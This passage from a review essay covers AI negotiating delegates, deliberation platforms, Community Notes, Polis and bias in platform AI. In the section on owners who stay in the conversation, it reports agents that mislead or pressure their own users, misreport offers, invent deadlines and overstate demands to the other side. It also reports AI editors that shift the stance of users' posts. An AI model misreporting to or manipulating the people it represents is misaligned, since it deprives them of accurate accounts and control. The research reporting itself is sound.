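Experiments without human owners can compare more models, including models from rival companies. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine now-dated models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. Stronger models generally obtained bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, but the seller's model mattered much more. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally. The difference may be partly because only the seller in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues knew the wholesale price.

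The agents also made mistakes that could cost their owners money. Some buying agents exceeded their budgets, and some selling agents accepted less than the wholesale price. Buying agents with large budgets settled sooner, even though they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. Those with smaller budgets got larger discounts on the same products, so a rich owner could do worse than a poor one with the same delegate.

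Liang and Xu studied supply contracts, in which a buyer who knows more about demand negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of them. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the cheapest class of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and none for the flagships.

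More capable models created more value, but they did not always keep more of it. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship, though capable, kept only 27 per cent of the value as a seller against other companies' flagships. In Project Deal, the more capable model got the better price, but the experiment used only Claude models, and the result may not hold when the two sides use different companies' models.

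One instruction did have a large effect. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was, using a discount factor. If an agent's discount factor is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents to it now. In the basic theory of alternating offers, the side that makes the first offer gets a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.9, the first side gets 53 per cent. If the first side's factor rises to 0.95, its share rises to 69 per cent.

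Stated patience explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the design produced. Because an owner can tell an agent to be more patient than the owner is, Liang and Xu treat patience as a setting that firms can choose. But their agents took the stated figures as facts. A real opponent might not believe the figures, and an impatient owner would still be worse off if the negotiation took longer.

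### Owners who stay in the conversation

An owner can also remain available during the negotiation. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 runs with seven bargaining games and eight models. The agent either received a description of the owner's preferences, with no user present, or had to ask a user about them in a private chat and get consent before closing a deal. Only one side had a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra.

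Pan and colleagues also tested a passive user, who always replied with something like "I'll leave it to you", and a user who answered questions only before the negotiation began. They used another model to search the transcripts for misconduct, including false statements, invented deadlines and promises outside the scope of the deal.

| | No user | Passive user | User active only at the start | Active user |
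|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payout | Baseline | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
| Misconduct towards the other side | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Misconduct towards the user | Not possible | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

The higher payouts came mostly from games about a single price or sum of money, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In two games where both parties could gain by trading different goods, an active user made no significant difference. Agents with a user took firmer positions and made smaller concessions. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand more often, in 17 per cent of runs compared with 3 per cent without a user. In one run, the user called a figure a target, not a minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

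Misconduct did not lead to higher payouts. Much of it was inaccurate reporting, such as telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of the runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in fewer than 2 per cent. A person with a weaker delegate could therefore have trouble telling how badly it was doing.

The 14.3 per cent has no baseline, because an agent cannot mislead an absent user. The presence of a user also changed how the agent learned its owner's preferences, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of being watched from the effect of having to ask about those preferences. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side. Real owners might also catch errors that the simulated user missed, or put more pressure on their agents.

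For groups, these results complicate the usual advice to keep a person involved. If the northerners supervised their delegates closely and the southerners had no time to, the northerners could get better prices even if everyone used the same model. If both sides supervised their delegates, their firmer positions might instead cause more negotiations to fail, though the main experiment did not test this.

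### Representatives in a public deliberation

Delegates also take part in political discussion on the public platform that *Habermolt* studies. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it looks for open deliberations and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements other agents proposed and may propose one of its own. The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze voting rule. If a user edits any of this, the platform recalculates the result.

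By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations. The researchers had no direct measure of whether an opinion was faithful to its user, so they measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. The similarity score was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In an extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran outside the platform, probably on a wider range of models, wrote equally similar opinions. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

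These findings suggest, but do not prove, that agents fill gaps in their information with whatever language models usually write about a topic. Some users may really have agreed with each other. Also, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who took the time for an interview may have held more distinctive views.

Users could correct agents' opinions that misrepresented them, but only 8 of 91 users ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not similar past ones, so an active agent can make more errors than its user has time to fix.

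The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a final statement from ten deliberations. They conclude that there is a trade-off between making a statement widely representative and making it specific enough to act on, as no method did best at both. The evidence for this is mixed because the two language models used as judges disagreed. When a prompt asked for a specific statement, one judge rated the result more representative than an ordinary summary in 26 per cent of clear comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent.

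*Habermolt* cites a stricter test of fidelity from Jarrett and colleagues (2025), that a delegate should lead to the same collective outcome that its owner would have reached in person. In the town with one assistant, random errors and shared errors would affect this outcome differently. Suppose the residents' delegates vote between policies A and B, and each votes as its owner would 61 per cent of the time, the rate at which the agents in Project Swap matched their owners on books. If the errors are independent, they reduce A's majority from 60 votes to an average of 52, and B wins about 29 per cent of the time.

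Errors that delegates share can instead take away the minority's veto. Suppose language models tend to write like northerners, and 7 of the 40 southern delegates submit the northern ranking. The remaining 33 southern rankings are too few for a veto under the proportional veto core, so the result changes from B to A, even though every resident has a delegate and nobody has changed their mind.

### From unequal delegates to unequal groups

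None of these experiments assigned delegates by social group. Project Deal assigned models person by person, so two groups of employees would have had about equal access to Opus on average. A gap between individuals becomes a gap between groups only if one group more often has better delegates and the groups deal with each other.

Suppose the northerners and southerners trade second-hand goods, and the price effects from Project Deal apply to them. Let n be the share of northerners with the stronger model and s the share of southerners with it. For every two sales, one in each direction, the average amount that moves from south to north is

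($2.68 + $2.45) × (n − s) = $5.13 × (n − s).

If 80 per cent of northerners and 30 per cent of southerners have the stronger model, the transfer comes to about $2.57, or 6 per cent of the $40 that changes hands. If every southerner makes one such sale and one such purchase a week, each loses $2.57 a week and each northerner gains $1.71. With equal access, the transfer is zero, whether everyone has the stronger model or nobody does. Trade within a group does not affect the gap between groups.

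Equal access may not be enough if the groups have different roles. If northerners own most of the flats and southerners rent them, giving everyone a better model could raise rents, provided the seller's model matters as much as Zhu and colleagues found. People with equally good models would also still differ in how they instruct and supervise them. If southerners have less time for interviews, their delegates will have less information about what they want.

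The effect also depends on what the delegates replace. If southerners used to do much worse than northerners when bargaining in person, even a mediocre delegate could narrow the gap. Project Deal had no market where employees bargained for themselves, so it cannot show whether people represented by Haiku did better or worse than they would have done alone. A gap is more likely to last if the losing group cannot afford a better model or does not realise it needs one. It could grow if the winners spend their gains on even better delegates, or shrink if strong models become cheap.

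### Data that would show a gap between groups

Researchers could adapt Project Deal's parallel markets to measure the effect on groups. Northerners would have the stronger model in one market and southerners would have it in the other, with the same people and goods in both. Suppose northerners gained $5 more per person than southerners when they had the stronger model, and $1 more when southerners had it. If the stronger model helps both groups equally, it shifts the gap by $2 in favor of whichever group has it, and the remaining $3 has other causes. A third market without delegates would show whether AI had widened or narrowed the existing gap.

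Outside an experiment, a platform would need to record each side's group, role, model and instructions, the price, and the worst deal each owner would have accepted. It would also need to include failed negotiations. Average prices by model would show that Haiku users paid more, but not that most Haiku users were southerners. The problem might not show up in satisfaction ratings at all, as may have happened in Project Deal. Many platforms do not know their users' social groups, and members of a minority may have good reasons not to disclose theirs to a company that also runs the other side's delegates.

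Parallel markets cannot show how groups respond to repeated losses, because people live with the results of only one market. A group might demand better delegates, stop trading with the other group or never notice its losses. To find out, researchers would have to follow real transactions for months. Giving one group worse delegates for that long would be hard to justify, so researchers may have to study places where access to good delegates is already unequal or where a public programme introduces better ones gradually.

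## Systems in public use: Community Notes, Polis and AI on social platforms

Some systems already combine the judgements of opposed groups on a large scale. In Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate these notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This is the bridging approach that the project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders also used. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced their own versions of Community Notes.

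### How Community Notes scores a note

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that the algorithm models each rating as

constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The constant reflects the average rating, and the rater term reflects how generous a person usually is. The algorithm infers the viewpoint numbers from the ratings alone, so people who rate the same notes alike get similar numbers. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoint numbers raises the expected rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note term measures approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. X typically displays a note if this term reaches 0.40.

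Suppose all 100 residents of the town with one assistant rate three notes about the disputed road. The constant is 0.5, everyone is equally generous, and the algorithm places northerners at 1 and southerners at −1. Residents who don't find a note helpful rate it 0.

| | Northerners who find it helpful | Southerners who find it helpful | Total | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% | 0 |
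| Second note | 60 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 84% | 0.30 |
| Third note | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90% | 0.40 |

X's earlier majority rule required 84 per cent approval, so it would have displayed the second and third notes. Bridging displays only the third. The note term estimates how someone midway between the groups would rate the note, relative to the constant. Using the midpoint here gives the 40 southerners as much weight as the 60 northerners. If the algorithm's zero point were closer to the northerners, their ratings would count for more.

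The real algorithm also penalises large numbers, a step the table omits. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the penalty on rater and note terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes approval to viewpoint where it can, and a note with few ratings seldom gets a high score.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X gives each person only one viewpoint number to avoid reading patterns into sparse data. This can hide other divisions. If older residents in both halves of the town supported a note and younger residents objected to it, the algorithm might find agreement between north and south but not detect the younger residents' objection.

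### The switch from majority voting

X replaced its majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32 to 39 per cent, so they disagreed more often but less along camp lines.

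Bertani and colleagues suggest that the rating rules may explain the rise. New contributors have to build a good rating record before they can write notes, and it is easier to find an obvious flaw in a note than to check its sources. Independent evaluators judged 160 notes and scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

The camps also weakened among contributors who were active in both periods, so new members alone do not explain the change. Other events might, such as Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began four days before the switch and may have changed what people wrote notes about.

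### Sharing, speed and coverage

Notes appear to reduce sharing once people can see them. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) uses data on 40,078 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. It compares posts that received a visible note with a synthetic control, a combination of other posts that had spread similarly before the note appeared. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report the 2025 study's main result as a 46 per cent drop in reposts after a note appears, and cite other researchers' estimate of 62 per cent.

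The programme probably reduces the total spread of misinformation by much less than these figures suggest, because notes often appear after most reposting has happened. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while half of all reposts happen within about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come kept halving every six hours, only 5 per cent would remain after 26 hours. A note that cut those by 46 per cent would prevent about 2 per cent of all reposts. Notes that appear sooner prevent more, but the delay may help to explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect on total retweets or likes.

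In July 2026, Elon Musk announced that X would send a direct message to anyone who interacted with a post that later received a note, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive* (2026). These messages could reach people who saw the post before the correction, but they would not undo those people's reposts.

Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9 per cent had "helpful" status and 88.1 per cent were still waiting for enough agreement, according to Selvam and colleagues. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2 per cent later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, contributors with views similar to its author's gave it more support, while those with opposing views gave it more negative ratings. Agreement between camps may therefore hold among the first raters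 but break down when more people see the note.

Notes were also more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health and from posts by influential users. Corrections may matter most on these posts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the monitoring organisation NewsGuard checked 189 posts containing false claims about the US midterm elections and found notes on only 13. That count does not distinguish posts for which nobody wrote a note from posts for which raters could not agree on one.

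Bridging makes manipulation harder, because supporters from one camp are not enough. However, Selvam and colleagues showed in simulations that a few coordinated accounts could imitate agreement between camps. About a tenth of the lower-scoring notes they examined were vulnerable to fewer than ten coordinated ratings. They tested only the core formula, without X's other defences, and X has since added protections. Some of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they had an interest in the result and the access to act on it.

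### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, though people's ratings still determine which notes appear. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that, within weeks, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had written more notes than any other contributor. By June 2026, a single AI system, the Community Writer, accounted for 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed. It comes from SpaceXAI, where the Community Notes team works, and uses versions of the company's Grok model.

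Miller and colleagues, who belong to that team, report that the number of notes displayed each day grew by 86 per cent in about a year. The Community Writer produced 52 per cent of displayed notes while using only 22 per cent of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes drafts that get poor early ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI systems and 30 per cent only from people. The team interprets the 42 per cent as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but it could also mean that some volunteers have stopped trying to compete.

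Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave the AI's notes a higher share of "helpful" ratings, although the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. Yet X displayed 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI could not start until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes did slightly better.

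Faster and less partisan notes improve a system that often corrects posts too late. But whoever runs the AI writers also influences which posts get notes and what raters can choose between, since raters can reject a slanted note but can't approve one that nobody has proposed. In the theory of the proportional veto core, the choice of options alone can change which group prevails. Indicator, a publication that tracks the programme, found that eight bots wrote half of the notes and that their topics and languages reflected how their operators had set them up. Human note-writing was already concentrated, however, with the most active 1 per cent of authors writing almost a third of the helpful notes in 2024, according to Indicator.

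### Polis and group-informed consensus

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, identifies agreement on short statements rather than on corrections. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time and can add their own. The software then groups people with similar votes, using no information about who they are.

Polis uses its group-informed consensus score to identify statements that every group supports. For each group, it adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, divides the first total by the second, and then multiplies the results for all groups. The additions stop a handful of votes from producing a score of exactly 0 or 1. In this example, the two groups are the town's northerners and southerners, and everyone votes.

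| | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners who agree | 60 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Southerners who agree | 12 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Total agreements | 72 | 70 |
| Calculation | 61/62 × 13/42 | 43/62 × 29/42 |
| Score | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores higher because the score multiplies support across groups, so low support in any one group greatly reduces it. Low gains have the same effect on Nash welfare.

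The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it divided the northerners into three groups of 20, each with the same mix of opinions as the original group. With no votes changed, the first statement would then score 0.27 and the second 0.22, because the northerners' weaker support for the second would count three times.

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that such choices matter in practice. Polis reports between two and five groups, whatever the structure of opinion. It also builds each grouping on the previous one, so an outsider can't reproduce the published groups from the votes alone. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. Polis replaces each missing vote with the statement's average (*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*,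 2026), so the position it assigns to someone who votes only a few times rests on little evidence.

Polis results usually feed into other processes, which make the final decisions. In Taiwan, Polis was one of several tools in a consultation on how to regulate Uber, and the government then allowed app-based taxis with licensed drivers and insurance. In Austria, more than 5,000 people took part in five conversations that informed a national climate assembly in 2022. The German left-wing movement Aufstehen used Polis in 2018 to ask 33,547 people what it should stand for. These cases show that many people will use such a system, but not that it changed the final decisions.

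Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis. A list of statements may not represent everyone even if each statement has a high consensus score. The guarantees for slates are meant to ensure that the list as a whole represents everyone.

### Training a model on public principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used the consensus score to help shape a language model. The project built on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults which rules a chatbot should follow. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive ones.

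The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Polis had found two groups, so a statement passed if about 85 per cent of each group agreed with it, and failed if agreement in either group was below about 72 per cent.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The cut-off gave the smaller group as much power to block a statement as the larger one. But a minority inside either group had no such power, and the groups came from voting patterns, not from communities participants identified with.

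Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Both models reflected different US political groups to about the same relative degree. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on accessibility, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

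The project shows that a developer can turn public votes into training rules with little loss in performance, but not that the model follows those rules, which the researchers had no direct way to measure. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A rule about protecting free speech and one about avoiding offence might both win support in every group, and the model would still have to choose between them when they conflict.

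### Platform AI that favours one side

Community Notes and Polis test content for support across groups, but other AI features on social platforms do not. Until 2026, for example, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts with AI. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on similar tasks. The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning of each text, then scored its stance before and after on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

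The models consistently shifted the stance of people's posts on most topics. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, they tended to make posts more favourable to gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and less favourable to atheism and the death penalty. A model's stated opinion only partly predicted the shift. For example, the models expressed positive views of atheism when asked directly, but still shifted other people's posts against it. Software trained on labelled examples scored the posts' stance, so some of the measured shift may reflect a change of style.

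Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when many people read edited posts. In each round, a person's new opinion is

λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read,

where λ is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion x into m × x + (1 − m) × ν. It thus pulls every post towards ν, the one opinion it leaves unchanged.

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.4, with λ = 0.3, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit moves the average post by 0.04. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, average opinion eventually rises by 0.076, almost twice as much, because each round of edits acts on opinions that earlier edits have already moved.

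In simulations on real social networks, using edits estimated from one of the models, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the direct effect. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority. But the simulations assume that people keep moving towards what they read and that those who use the AI apply it to every post. Both assumptions could overstate the effect, because people may write some posts without the AI and also respond to news, personal experience and campaigns on the other side.

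The team's audit of X's "Explain this post" button used the prompt X had published for the feature. The researchers asked Grok five times to explain each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, which produced 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it.

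Removing X's instructions one at a time showed that the main cause was the one telling Grok to be truthful and to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, neither the difference in support nor the difference in opposition was statistically significant. A single sentence in a prompt can therefore bias a shared model towards one side for everyone who presses the button. The audit covers one topic and a small set of old posts, and another language model classified the claims. It did not measure whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

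### Chatbots that moderate opinion

Other research suggests that AI can reduce polarisation. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, cites a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in which people who discussed politics with chatbots tended to moderate their views. He also cites a Brennan Center report in which chatbots pushed back against false claims of election fraud. He argues that this happens because chatbots tend to give the most common answer in their training data, much as a few television networks once gave most Americans the same news.

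His column doesn't give the size or duration of the effect, so it is weak evidence about whole populations. The experimental evidence for milder effects is stronger. Huq and colleagues found reduced segregation in their own experiment, and they cite earlier work in which AI-suggested replies increased trust between conversation partners.

Moderation and bias can also occur together. Suppose the AI from the network example edits two posts, moving one from a stance of 0.9 to 0.89 and the other from 0.3 to 0.35. The gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.54, while the average rises from 0.60 to 0.62. Measured polarisation would therefore fall even though the AI had shifted the posts towards one side overall. Mihm warns that a new consensus could come at the expense of minority views.

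### Volunteers, missing comparisons and easy issues

The people who use these systems choose to do so. Community Notes had between 30,000 and 40,000 active authors a month in 2024, a tiny share of X's users. The organiser of a Polis conversation decides whom to invite, and Aufstehen's participants were mostly people already interested in the movement. Even the chatbot constitution's sample, which was chosen to match the population, excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. As with the peacebuilders, a statement that participants approve of could still anger many people who did not take part.

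Public records also rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can compare posts before and after a note appears, but they can't observe the same country with and without Community Notes. X could learn more by assigning different display rules to randomly chosen posts, and a government could do so by running parallel consultations with different methods. Neither experiment would capture every effect, because users talk to one another and laws apply to everyone.

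A third difficulty is interpreting the scores. Bridging selects content that both camps already approve of, so high approval on both sides is not evidence that the camps have moved closer together. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a useful measure of common ground should also consider how much an issue matters to people, because the most widely approved statements may be the least relevant. In the chatbot project, people mostly agreed about how AI should behave, and the researchers dropped the statements that divided them. In the town, "the road needs repairs" could easily outscore every statement about who should control the road.
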